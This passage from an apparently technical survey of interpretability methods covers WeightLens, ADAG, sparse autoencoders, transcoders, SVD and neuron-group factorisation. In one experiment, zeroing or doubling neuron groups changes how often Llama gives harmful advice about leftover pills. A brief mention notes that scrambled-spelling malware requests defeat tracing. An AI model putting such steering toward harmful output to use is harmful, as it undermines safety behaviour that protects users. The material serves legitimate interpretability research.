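Giving the explainer the raw evidence from both sources generally worked better for predicting what activates a feature, while writing separate descriptions and joining them worked better for predicting the feature's effects. Some public labels already use both kinds of evidence. On Neuronpedia, a site that publishes descriptions of features, an explainer labeled one feature "Celtic languages and culture" after comparing the tokens that activate it with those it promotes.

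Output descriptions can also help when there is no activating text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 features in Gemma-2 2B that Neuronpedia had classed as dead, meaning no text in its dataset activated them. They built prompts from the tokens the features promote or suppress. The prompts activated 62% of the features trained on the residual stream but only 9.1% of those trained on MLP outputs. Most of the successful prompts contained only a beginning-of-text marker and one token, so the results show that the features can activate, but not that they matter in ordinary text.

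### WeightLens

The other method in *Circuit Insights*, WeightLens, describes a transcoder feature from the weights, without a text dataset or an explainer:

1. Compare the feature's input direction with every token's embedding, and keep tokens whose scores are far above the average.
2. Compare the input direction with the output vectors of features in earlier layers. If an earlier feature stands out, add the tokens from its description to the list.
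3. Run the model on each candidate token and keep only those that activate the feature.
4. Merge different forms of the same word. If desired, add the tokens that the feature's output vector promotes.

For Gemma-2-2B, the first step uses a threshold of 4.5 standard deviations and the second uses a threshold of 3. If the scores followed a bell curve, about one of the 256,000 tokens would pass the first step by chance, and about 20 of an earlier layer's 16,000 features would pass the second. The third step is therefore important because it removes tokens that seem related to the feature but do not activate it.

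WeightLens found descriptions for 58.8% of the features in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. In an evaluation of about 250 features per layer, a language model wrote sentences to match each description. Sentences based on WeightLens descriptions generally activated the feature as well as or better than those based on descriptions from methods that use activating text. This is partly expected, because WeightLens has already checked that its tokens activate the feature. WeightLens did worse on purity, which measures whether the feature stays inactive on unrelated text, so its descriptions were often correct but incomplete.

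The features without a description mostly depend on context, so no single token reliably activates them. Descriptions from activating text were also poor for these features. WeightLens can therefore describe the easier features with little compute, but it leaves the harder ones unexplained. It also relies on the structure of transcoders and cannot be applied directly to SAEs.

### Describing groups with ADAG

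Top passages and token lists both focus on the position where a component is active, but the cause may lie much earlier in the text and the effect much later. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the eight preceding tokens explain a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Their system instead describes neurons by the input tokens they depend on and the predictions they affect.

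ADAG starts from an attribution graph, a map of the neurons that contributed to an answer and the connections between them. To measure a neuron's effect on each likely next token, it uses the score from the researchers' earlier work, with the token's final score as the measure of behaviour. It treats the input side in a similar way. For a neuron with activation $a$, the estimated contribution of input token $i$ is

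$$x_i\cdot\frac{\partial a}{\partial x_i}$$

where $x_i$ is the token's embedding.

The system then groups neurons that are similar in both respects. It measures each similarity with the cosine, replaces negative values with zero, and takes the harmonic mean of the two, $2AB/(A+B)$. If two neurons have an input similarity of 0.9 but an output similarity of −0.5, the result is zero, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.2. This helps keep neurons with opposite effects apart. Language models write separate descriptions of each group's inputs and outputs, and a simulator chooses the best.

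The researchers tested the descriptions on eight groups that people had selected for the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The automated descriptions scored about the same as a human expert's for inputs (0.77 against 0.78) and higher for outputs (0.81 against 0.65). But each automated score was the best of 20 attempts, and for outputs Claude Haiku 4.5 both wrote the descriptions and made the predictions used to score them.

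When ADAG formed its own groups, some labels matched the groups' effects. Setting the "Dallas Texas" group to zero reduced the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7% and raised that of "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Most groups had little effect on the top answers when removed alone.

A second experiment used a prompt that sometimes leads Llama to give dangerous advice about leftover pills. With the neurons unchanged, 28% of the replies were harmful. The researchers then set each group's activations to zero or doubled them, and generated 50 replies each time.

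| Group's label | Harmful replies at zero | Harmful replies when doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% | 90% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 56% | 38% |
| Medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
| Urgent medication reminders | 0% | 52% |

Removing the first group makes harmful replies much more common, as its label suggests. Removing the "medication safety deflection" group eliminated harmful replies, even though a larger contribution from this group went with fewer of them across different versions of the prompt. The researchers think the "urgent medication reminders" group is mainly responsible for following instructions in general. Since every prompt in the dataset concerned medication, even general-purpose neurons could easily receive a medical label.

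## Training a sparse replacement for the layer

An MLP layer's output is exactly the sum of its neurons' contributions, but neurons may be the wrong parts to describe. If the superposition hypothesis is right and features overlap across neurons, someone could describe every neuron correctly and still not know which features the layer uses.

The earlier example with five features in two dimensions suggests a way around this, because five units, one for each direction, could identify any feature that was active alone. We knew the directions in that example, but for a real model we have to train a second network to find them. This produces a much longer list of parts, few of which are active on any given token, and their sum only approximates the layer's output.

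### Sparse autoencoders on the output

The simplest replacement is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which takes the layer's output $y$ and tries to rebuild it:

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,y+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat y=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each feature has an input direction (a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$), an activation (an entry of $z$) and an output vector (a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$), just as a neuron does. Training minimises

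$$\lVert y-\hat y\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i z_i$$

The first term rewards an accurate copy. The second is a sparsity penalty, and raising $\lambda$ leaves fewer features active but makes the copy less accurate. The penalty sums the activations as a convenient substitute for counting the active features. A count would be ideal, but it doesn't change when an activation changes slightly, so it gives training no gradient to follow.

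The substitute penalty also makes activations too small. Suppose the right activation for a feature is 1 and its output vector has length 1. For an activation $z$, the loss is then $(1-z)^2+\lambda z$, which is lowest at $z=1-\lambda/2$. Two newer designs avoid this. TopK keeps the $k$ largest activations, sets the rest to zero and needs no penalty. JumpReLU sets an activation to zero if it is below a learned threshold and otherwise leaves it unchanged. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) combines JumpReLU with a penalty on the squared difference between the number of active features and a target, and uses an approximate gradient to train the thresholds.

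An SAE describes the vector that the layer produced, but not how the layer produced it. Suppose a feature in front of the three-neuron layer from the worked example has the output vector (0, 1), and an SAE feature behind the layer has the input direction (0, 1). How strongly the first feature drives the second depends on which neurons are active. On the input (2, 1), neuron 3 is inactive, and each extra unit of the first feature adds 2 to the second. On the input (1, 2), neuron 3 is active as well, and each extra unit adds 5.

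Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) give a more realistic case in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. An experiment on one text may show that a feature for Polish surnames before the layer activates some feature after it. We still wouldn't know whether English surnames would also activate that feature, or whether Polish surnames always do.

### Transcoders

A transcoder has the same form as an SAE, but it takes the layer's input $x$ and predicts the layer's output:

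$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \mathrm{TC}(x)=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

$$\text{loss}=\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x)-\mathrm{TC}(x)\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i z_i$$

The transcoder is itself a plain MLP layer, only wider and with far fewer active units, so we can run the model with it in place of the original layer.

Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders and MLP-output SAEs for GPT-2 small, Pythia 410M and Pythia 1.4B. Each had 32 times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions, which for GPT-2 small is 24,576 features, or eight times the number of neurons. They trained on 60 million tokens of web text, a small amount by later standards. They then swapped each replacement into the model and measured next-token loss on 3.2 million tokens. For a given L0, transcoders did as well as SAEs or better in all three models, and their advantage seemed to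 grow with model size. But the researchers tuned the learning rate for transcoders and reused it for the SAEs, so better-tuned SAEs might have closed the gap.

A rater also compared interpretability by hand, using 50 random features from a Pythia 410M transcoder and 50 from an SAE with a similar L0 and loss. The rater saw the text that most activated each feature, without knowing which network the feature came from, and found a pattern in 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features. A difference of three in 50 could easily be chance. The kind of pattern differed more, with 16 of the interpretable SAE features responding to a particular token regardless of context, compared with six of the transcoder features.

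### A fixed weight and a changing activation

The main attraction of transcoders is that they separate what is constant about a connection from what depends on the text. Suppose feature $i$ in an earlier layer has the output vector $d_i$, and feature $j$ in a later layer has the input direction $e_j$. The direct contribution of $i$ to the input of $j$ is

$$z_i(x)\,(d_i\cdot e_j)$$

The dot product depends only on the transcoders' weights, and the activation $z_i(x)$ is the only factor that changes with the text.

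For example, let feature A have the output vector (2, 1) and feature B the input direction (1, −0.5). The fixed weight is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. On three texts, we might see the following:

| Text | Activation of A | A's contribution to B | All other contributions, with B's bias | Activation of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 | −2 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | −2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Each unit of A's activation adds 1.5 to B's input, whatever the text. On the second text, this is too little to activate B, and on the third, something else activates B without A. To find what else could activate B, we can list every earlier feature with a large fixed weight into B, without running any text.

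The formula simplifies layer normalisation to multiplication by a constant. It covers only the direct path, so effects that pass through intermediate features need their own terms. When an attention head carries the contribution from one token to another, the formula includes a factor for how strongly the head attends to the source token. Dunefsky and colleagues treat this factor as fixed, so their method doesn't explain why the head attends to that token.

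As a test, the researchers tried to work out what some GPT-2 features respond to without looking at the text that activates them. For feature 355 in layer 8, they traced contributions back to features in the first layer, then checked which token embeddings those features respond to. The current token was a semicolon, and earlier tokens included an opening bracket, surnames and years such as 1973. The researchers guessed that the feature responds to semicolons inside academic citations, and the text that activates it most included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

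The fixed weights are harder to use in large transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues found that many of the largest weights connect features with no apparent relation. With millions of features sharing one residual stream, some output vectors will overlap with some input directions by accident. If the two features are never active on the same text, the weight has no effect on the model. The researchers therefore multiply each weight by the average activation of the earlier feature, counting each token in proportion to the later feature's activation:

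$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[z_j z_i]}{\mathbb{E}[z_j]}\,(d_i\cdot e_j)$$

For a feature that promotes the names of games, this adjustment removed many unrelated connections and kept sensible ones, such as a feature for ultimate frisbee. But the adjusted weights are no longer independent of the text. They also miss inhibition, because if one feature always silences another, the two are never active together and the adjusted weight is zero.

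### Skip transcoders

When only $k$ features are active, small changes to a transcoder's input can move its output in at most $k$ directions. An MLP layer with thousands of active neurons has no such limit. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, therefore add a linear path from input to output:

$$f(x)=W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}})+W_{\text{skip}}\,x+b_{\text{dec}}$$

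The linear path can model the nearly linear part of the layer's behaviour, leaving the features to model the rest. Training minimises only the squared error, because TopK fixes the number of active features. The researchers used 8 billion tokens, over 100 times as many as the first transcoder study did.

The table compares SAEs on MLP outputs with skip transcoders, each with 32 active features. The interpretability scores are the percentages of correct judgements on the fuzzing and detection tests. The last two columns show how much next-token loss increases after the swap.

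| Model | Features | Fuzzing: SAE | Fuzzing: skip | Detection: SAE | Detection: skip | Loss increase: SAE | Loss increase: skip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 32,768 | 74.6 | 86.4 | 70.2 | 80.9 | 1.10% | 0.73% |
| Pythia 410M | 65,536 | 78.4 | 89.5 | 72.7 | 83.8 | 0.49% | 0.43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 131,072 | 77.2 | 85.7 | 71.7 | 79.4 | 1.50% | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 131,072 | 80.5 | 84.6 | 75.8 | 79.6 | 1.60% | 0.53% |

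Skip transcoders did better in every comparison. The researchers also report an ordinary transcoder for one model in the table, Pythia 160M, where it scored 85.4 on fuzzing and 78.7 on detection. Most of the gain in interpretability therefore came from predicting the output from the input, and the linear path added little.

The linear path mattered more for the loss. The ordinary transcoder raised the loss by 1.23%, slightly more than the SAE did, which conflicts with the earlier finding that transcoders match or beat SAEs on loss. With 64 active features, the ordinary transcoder raised it by 1.46%, although doubling the number of active features should allow a better copy of the layer. That training run may have gone badly.

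The gain in interpretability is also much larger than in the blind comparison by Dunefsky and colleagues. This may be because their SAE took the MLP layer's input, as a transcoder does, whereas these SAEs took its output. The text that activates a feature may be easier to describe if the feature responds to the layer's input.

A drawback of the linear path is that $W_{\text{skip}}$ is a dense matrix that nobody has labelled. It lowers the error partly by moving some of the output out of the list of features. Connections can still be traced, since an earlier feature's contribution passes through $W_{\text{skip}}$ also with a fixed weight. In Gemma 3 models, McDougall and colleagues found that adding the path lowered the FVU at a given L0. On an example prompt, it also reduced the number of features needed to account for a given share of the influence on the answer.

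### Cross-layer transcoders

If we train a separate transcoder for each layer, the same concept often appears again and again. For an analogy prompt that mentions Copenhagen, Ameisen and colleagues found a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. A cross-layer transcoder can replace such a chain with one feature, because a feature that takes its input at one layer can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

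$$\hat y_\ell=\sum_{\ell'\le\ell}W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,z_{\ell'},\qquad z_{\ell'}=\mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell'}\,x_{\ell'})$$

Training fits all the layers at once, with the loss

$$\sum_\ell\lVert\hat y_\ell-y_\ell\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_{\ell,i}\tanh\big(c\,\lVert d_{\ell,i}\rVert\,z_{\ell,i}\big)$$

Here $d_{\ell,i}$ joins all of a feature's output vectors into one long vector. Multiplying by its length prevents training from reducing the penalty just by making activations smaller and output vectors longer. The tanh function levels off at 1, so a strong activation is penalized only slightly more than a moderate one, and the penalty is closer to a count of active features.

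The researchers trained cross-layer transcoders on an 18-layer model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, of which 88 were active per token on average, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. For Haiku, a transcoder with 30 million features had 235 active per token on average and an error of 21.7%. At equal size, cross-layer transcoders did better than separate transcoders for each layer on reconstruction, sparsity and automated interpretability scores, and both did much better than neurons with weak activations set to zero.

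A harder test replaces every MLP layer at once. When the largest cross-layer transcoder replaced all the MLP layers in the 18-layer model, the model predicted the same top token as the original on half of the test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher.

The extra outputs make the transcoder much larger. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source training library and describes a cross-layer transcoder for Llama 3.2 1B with 65,536 features in each of 16 layers. A single matrix between one layer's features and the 2,048-dimensional residual stream has 134 million entries. Separate transcoders for each layer need 32 such matrices, or 4.3 billion parameters. The cross-layer version needs 16 for the inputs and 136 for the outputs, or about 20 billion parameters,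 while the model itself has roughly one billion. Training took 17 hours on eight high-end GPUs with 300 million tokens. The library's transcoders for GPT-2 and Llama explain about 70% to 80% of the variance.

Merging a chain into one feature also hides any steps that the model takes in sequence. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* gives an example in a toy model, where the sparsity penalty favours several one-step routes over the true multi-step one.

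### Components that are whole linear maps

Every feature so far adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation. This is an awkward way to represent an operation that works on many different inputs. *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* (Lindsey, Chen and colleagues) gives the example of addition. Transcoders for Anthropic's models contained features for single facts such as "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5". Covering every pair of last digits this way takes 55 features, even if we ignore their order. Other research suggests that models represent numbers geometrically, so that a simple transformation can add them.

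Lindsey and colleagues replace the layer with a sparse mixture of linear transforms, or MOLT:

$$f(x)=\sum_t\phi(e_t\cdot x-b_t)\,U_tV_t\,x$$

The first factor determines whether transform $t$ is active and how strongly, and the matrix $U_tV_t$ determines what the transform does to the input. Full matrices would need too many parameters, so each transform has a limited rank and can write to only a limited number of directions. The best mix of ranks the researchers found had one transform of rank 512 for every two of rank 256, four of rank 128, eight of rank 64 and sixteen of rank 32. A sparsity penalty, scaled by the size of each matrix, keeps most transforms inactive.

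On the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the smallest MOLTs had lower error at the same L0 than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much compute. In a separate test on the 18-layer model, they also matched the original layer's response to small input changes more closely than transcoders did.

But L0 here counts a whole transform as one active component, even though a transform of rank 512 has about as many parameters as 512 transcoder features and can write to 512 directions. We can describe when a transform is active fairly easily (one responds to full stops, another to Spanish text). To describe what it does, we also need features for its input and output, for instance from SAEs, and the results so far are mixed. Some transforms appeared redundant, such as a "France" transform that carried the influence of a "France" feature to a "Paris" feature.

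Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, developed a related design, the Mixture of Decoders, at about the same time. It keeps a dense hidden layer $h$ of about the same width as the original and uses a sparse set of coefficients $a_n$ to choose among many output matrices:

$$f(x)=\sum_n a_n\,W_n^\top h$$

With 21,490 components for one GPT-2 layer, separate output matrices would need 51 billion numbers. The researchers therefore derive all of them from a shared matrix $D$. Component $n$ has only a vector $c_n$, which rescales the coordinates of the shared output, and the formula becomes

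$$f(x)=\Big(\sum_n a_n c_n\Big)\odot D^\top h$$

Suppose the shared output $D^\top h$ is (1, 2) and two components are active. The first has coefficient 1 and scaling vector (1, 0.5), so it contributes (1, 1). The second has coefficient 0.5 and scaling vector (2, 4), so it contributes (1, 4). The output is their sum, (2, 5). If a scaling vector has no zeros, the component's matrix keeps the full rank of $D$, so the output isn't limited to a few directions even when few components are active.

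Oldfield and colleagues trained Mixture of Decoders layers on 480 million tokens for four models, the largest being Llama 3.2 3B. The layers had the same number of parameters as the transcoders used for comparison. They had lower next-token loss than transcoders and skip transcoders at every number of active components, and their reconstruction error was up to ten times smaller. Single components were about as good as transcoder features at identifying things like the topic of a news article. They also did about as well when the researchers amplified them and had language models judge the resulting text for a common theme.

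In this formula, however, most of the computation happens in $D^\top h$, which is as dense as the original layer. The sparse components only rescale its coordinates, which mean little on their own. Much of the reconstruction's accuracy may therefore come from the part of the layer that remains unexplained.

### Public collections

Few people need to train these networks from scratch, since several large collections are public. Google DeepMind (2025) released Gemma Scope 2 in December. It covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, in both base and chat versions. Another widely used set covers the Qwen 3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, used this set to find features for a word such as "accountant" that are active before the model writes "an".

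| Collection | Type | Models | Features | Target L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope 2 | SAEs on MLP outputs | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | 16k or 256k per layer | 10 or 100 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Transcoders, with or without a linear path | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | 16k or 256k per layer | 10 or 100 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Cross-layer transcoders | Gemma 3, 270M and 1B | 256k or 512k | 50 or 150 |
| Qwen 3 transcoders | Transcoders with ReLU | Qwen 3, 0.6B to 14B | 163,840 per layer | Not fixed |

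Four layers of each Gemma model also have more combinations of width and L0, which help to check whether a finding depends on that choice. The SAEs in Gemma Scope 2 take the MLP output after its normalisation, so their features describe the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream. The open-source library *circuit-tracer* uses public transcoders to trace how features contribute to a prediction.

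### The error term

No replacement reproduces the layer perfectly. The usual practice is to compute what is missing on each token and carry it along as one extra term:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=b_{\text{dec}}+\sum_i z_i\,d_i+\varepsilon(x)$$

If the true output is (1, 2) and the transcoder gives (0.8, 1.5), the error term $\varepsilon$ is (0.2, 0.5). Adding it back makes the sum exact, but this is not evidence that the features are right. A transcoder with no active features and no bias would also give an exact sum, with an error term of (1, 2).

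Ameisen and colleagues do this for every layer when they study a prompt, and they also freeze the attention patterns and normalisation at their values on that prompt. The resulting "local replacement model" gives exactly the same output as the original, but only on that prompt, because the error terms would differ on any other. In a graph of the computation, each error term is a node that influences later features but has no inputs, so tracing stops there.

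The share of influence that passes through error nodes shows how incomplete an explanation is, and the researchers measure this in two ways. The replacement score is the share of influence on the answer that can be traced back to the input tokens through features alone. The completeness score gives partial credit by measuring how much of each important node's input comes from nodes other than error nodes. In one example, the cross-layer transcoder had a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80. Separate transcoders scored 0.37 and 0.78, so they explained nearly as much of each step, but much less of the influence could be traced all the way back to the input.

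Averages can hide prompts where the explanation fails completely. Haiku refused a request for malware written with scrambled spelling and capitalization, but the researchers could not trace the cause of the refusal because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. Such text is rare in training data, and the transcoder had probably learned few features for it. This limits the method's use in safety work, where unusual prompts are often the ones that matter.

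### Feature splitting and absorption

The sparsity objective can also produce features that don't match the concepts a person would choose. Suppose a model represents "starts with L" and "lion" as two perpendicular directions, $g$ and $s$, each of length 1. On "lamp" the vector to rebuild is $g$, and on "lion" it is $g+s$. Two sets of features can rebuild both vectors perfectly:

| | Separate features | Absorbed feature |
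|---|---|---|
| Output vectors | $g$ and $s$ | $g$ and $(g+s)/\sqrt2$ |
| Active on "lamp" | "starts with L" | "starts with L" |
| Active on "lion" | "starts with L" and "lion" | combined feature only |
| Number active on "lion" | 2 | 1 |
| Sum of activations on "lion" | 2 | 1.41 |

Training favours a set of features in which the "starts with L" feature stays inactive on "lion", even though the word starts with L. This happens whether the penalty counts active features or adds up their activations, and is called feature absorption. A label based on the text that activates the feature would seem correct, because the exceptions never appear in that text. Ameisen and colleagues describe the typical result as a feature for US cities other than New York and Los Angeles.

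Feature splitting has a similar cause. A wide dictionary has room for a separate feature for each common combination of a concept and its context, so it can use one active feature where a smaller dictionary would need two. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each feature covered only some of the prompts, and the features became more specific as the transcoder grew. A smaller transcoder would have more general features but would leave more of the layer's output in the error term.

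Predicting the output from the input doesn't solve splitting or absorption, since the sparsity objective stays the same. Paulo and colleagues found about as much absorption in transcoders as in SAEs, though their measurements were noisy. Matryoshka training, which McDougall and colleagues used for Gemma Scope 2, is a more direct remedy. It trains the first features in the dictionary to approximate the layer's output reasonably well on their own, and later features add detail. A general feature near the front then has to activate on "lion" too, because the more specific feature isn't always available. It is still unclear whether this also prevents splitting.

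Ameisen and colleagues instead sort related features into groups by hand and treat each group as one component. This takes a lot of work and probably loses information. It also makes prompts hard to compare, because which features in a group are active may vary from prompt to prompt.

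## Factoring the layer's activations or its weights

Transcoders and SAEs describe an MLP layer through a second network, whose features need not correspond to the neurons that produced the output. Three other methods build their components from the model's own neurons or weights. Singular value decomposition splits a weight matrix into perpendicular directions. Semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation looks for groups of neurons that tend to be active together. Parameter decomposition breaks the weight matrices into thousands of small pieces, trained so that the model needs only a few for each token.

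### Singular value decomposition

Singular value decomposition (SVD) is a standard operation in linear algebra that requires no text and no training. For the output matrix of an MLP layer, it gives

$$W_{\text{out}}=\sum_k\sigma_k\,u_k w_k^\top$$

Each $u_k$ is a direction in the residual stream, and each $w_k$ holds one weight per neuron. The singular value $\sigma_k$ measures how much the matrix stretches a pattern of activations that matches $w_k$. The $u_k$ all have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, and the same is true of the $w_k$. If $a$ holds the neurons' activations, the layer's output is

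$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=\sum_k\sigma_k\,(w_k\cdot a)\,u_k+b_{\text{out}}$$

This is another exact split into fixed directions with changing activations. In GPT-2 small it has at most 768 terms per layer instead of 3,072, because only 768 perpendicular directions fit in the residual stream. We can decompose the input matrix in the same way, but not the whole layer, since the nonlinearity lies between the two matrices.

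The three-neuron layer from the earlier worked example has the output vectors (1, 0), (−1, 2) and (0, 3). On the input (2, 1), its activations are 2, 1 and 0, and its output is (1, 2). SVD splits this output as follows:

| | Direction 1 | Direction 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output direction $u_k$ | (−0.17, 0.98) | (0.98, 0.17) |
| Singular value $\sigma_k$ | 3.65 | 1.28 |
| Weights on neurons 1, 2 and 3 | −0.05, 0.59, 0.81 | 0.77, −0.50, 0.41 |
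| Match with the activations, $w_k\cdot a$ | 0.49 | 1.04 |
| Contribution | (−0.31, 1.77) | (1.31, 0.23) |

We can label the directions with the unembedding, as we did for neurons. With the token vectors (1, 0) for "cat", (0, 1) for "dog" and (−1, 0) for "the", direction 1 mainly promotes "dog", and direction 2 promotes "cat" over "the". As with gated neurons, both ends of each token list matter, and the sign of $u_k$ is meaningful only together with the sign of $w_k$.

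The example also shows why requiring perpendicular directions is a strong assumption. The output vectors of neurons 2 and 3 point in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.89. If those two vectors were the layer's real features, SVD could not return both. It returns a direction between them, then a second, perpendicular direction that mixes all three neurons. Superposition would make this worse, because SVD cannot return more directions than there are dimensions.

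SVD also doesn't account for which activations occur in practice. Neuron 3 has the largest weight in direction 1 because its output vector is long, although it is inactive on this input and might be inactive on nearly all text. The singular directions depend on the arbitrary scale of each neuron's activation. Dividing neuron 2's output vector by 10 and scaling up its input direction to compensate moves the singular directions to almost exactly (0, 1) and (1, 0).

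### Singular directions inside circuits

Even if the singular directions are not the model's features, a behaviour might depend on only a few of them. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, tested this in GPT-2 small. They applied SVD to the input and output matrices of every MLP layer and to the combined matrices of every attention head, after adding an extra row to each matrix for the bias. They then gave each singular direction a mask $m_k$ between 0 and 1. A mask of 1 leaves the direction alone, and a mask of 0 replaces its input with the value from an altered prompt that has a different correct answer. With the model's weights frozen, they trained the masks to minimise

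$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p\,\Vert\,p_m\big)+\lambda\sum_k m_k$$

where $p$ and $p_m$ are the predictions of the original and the masked model. The second term pushes the masks towards zero, so a direction keeps a high mask only if the predictions suffer without it.

The researchers used three tasks. In the first, the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In the second, it predicts the end year of an event that began in, say, 1314. In the third, it predicts the right pronoun after "So David is a really great friend, isn't".

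| Task | Directions kept | KL divergence | Same answer as the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 8.7% | 0.21 | 77% |
| Later year | 4.8% | 0.23 | 33% |
| Pronoun | 3.2% | 0.13 | 86% |

The pronoun result is strong, since accuracy fell only from 77% to 75% with 97% of the directions masked. On the name task it fell from 79% to 70%. The year task looks much worse, but many years are correct, so a different answer may still be correct. Keeping the directions with the largest singular values gave a higher KL divergence than keeping the learned selection, which fits the objection that singular values are a poor guide to which directions the model uses.

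Ahmad and colleagues also projected singular directions onto the vocabulary. Their examples come from attention heads, but the calculation is the same for an MLP layer's output matrix. The top tokens for one direction in the tenth layer are "His", "his" and "He". Its average activation was 0.12 when the prompt called for "he" and −0.45 when it called for "she".

Another direction, in the last layer, has a very large singular value (22.07), and its top tokens, "herself", "Her" and "hers", suggest a gender component. However, its learned mask was almost zero. Its average activation was 0.76 on "he" prompts and 0.77 on "she" prompts, so it pushes towards feminine words about equally on both and cannot help the model choose between them. The masking method would miss any other effect of this constant push, because it replaces the activation with the value from the altered prompt, which is nearly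 the same.

To test the gender directions, the researchers replaced each direction's activation with its average for the opposite gender. This changed 83.5% of the model's "he" answers to "she", but only 4.7% of its "she" answers to "he". Also doubling the singular values raised the figures to 100% and 67%, and multiplying the values by five instead raised both to 100%. The directions affect the answer but do not fully control it at normal strength, and something besides these directions also seems to favor "she".

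The masks can only select from the directions that SVD provides. If a task uses a direction halfway between two singular directions, the method has to keep both. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and acknowledge that they have no formal argument for why singular directions should correspond to meaningful operations.

### Groups of neurons that are active together

Activations contain information that the weights lack, namely which neurons the model uses together. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, extract it with semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation (SNMF). They run a model on a set of texts and put the activations of one MLP layer into a matrix $A$, with a row for each neuron and a column for each token. They then look for two smaller matrices whose product is close to $A$:

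$$\min_{Z,\;Y\ge 0}\lVert A-ZY\rVert^2$$

Each column of $Z$ describes a group of neurons by giving every neuron a weight, which can be negative. Each entry of $Y$ is a nonnegative coefficient for how strongly a group contributes to a token's activations. The user chooses the number of groups.

Without the constraint on $Y$, SVD would give the closest approximation for any number of groups. SNMF keeps the constraint, which increases the error but makes the groups easier to interpret. Earlier work on images found that factorisations limited to nonnegative numbers tend to produce recognisable parts, such as eyes and noses, because parts can be added but not subtracted. This argument applies less fully to SNMF, because the weights inside its groups can be negative, so two groups can still cancel on some neurons.

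The method alternates between two updates, starting from random values. With $Y$ fixed, the best $Z$ comes from ordinary least squares, with a small constant $\lambda$ for stability:

$$Z\leftarrow AY^\top(YY^\top+\lambda I)^{-1}$$

With $Z$ fixed, the method multiplies each coefficient by a factor that is never negative:

$$Y\leftarrow Y\odot\sqrt{\frac{[Z^\top A]_+ +[Z^\top Z]_-Y}{[Z^\top A]_- +[Z^\top Z]_+Y}}$$

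Here $[M]_+$ keeps the positive entries of a matrix, and $[M]_-$ keeps the absolute values of the negative ones. Suppose there is only one group, with weights (2, 1, 0), and the activations on a token are (4, 2, 0). The correct coefficient is 2. If the coefficient starts at 1, the first update multiplies it by $\sqrt{10/5}$, which gives 1.41. The next update gives 1.68, and further updates approach 2.

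At each step, the method also keeps only the largest 1% of the weights in each group and sets the rest to zero. In Llama 3.1 8B, where a layer has 14,336 neurons, this leaves about 143 neurons per group. For GPT-2 small, the researchers kept 5%, or about 154 neurons.

Once we have a group $z_i$, the layer's own output matrix converts it into a direction in the residual stream:

$$f_i=W_{\text{out}}\,z_i=\sum_j z_{ij}\,v_j$$

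In the three-neuron layer, a group with weights (2, 1, 0) has the output vector 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (−1, 2) = (1, 2). If the group's coefficient on a token is 1.5, it contributes (1.5, 3) to that token. We can label a group using either the tokens with the highest coefficients in $Y$ or the vocabulary projection of $f_i$. One group in Llama 3.1 8B had high coefficients on forms of the word "resonate", and another on words for implementing or establishing something. A neuron can belong to several groups, so the method can handle polysemantic neurons.

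### Comparing neuron groups with SAEs

Shafran and colleagues factored layers of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 small into 100 to 400 groups. They used only 200 sentences as training text, ten for each of 20 concepts. They compared the groups with large public SAEs trained on MLP outputs, and with 100-feature SAEs that they trained on the same 200 sentences.

One test examined what activates each group. A language model described the group from the tokens with the highest coefficients, then wrote five sentences that fit the description and five neutral ones that did not. Because the method has no encoder to compute coefficients on new text, the researchers measured the cosine similarity between the group's weights and the layer's activations, and took the highest value in each sentence. The score is the logarithm of a ratio, the average similarity for fitting sentences divided by the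 average for neutral ones, so zero means no difference.

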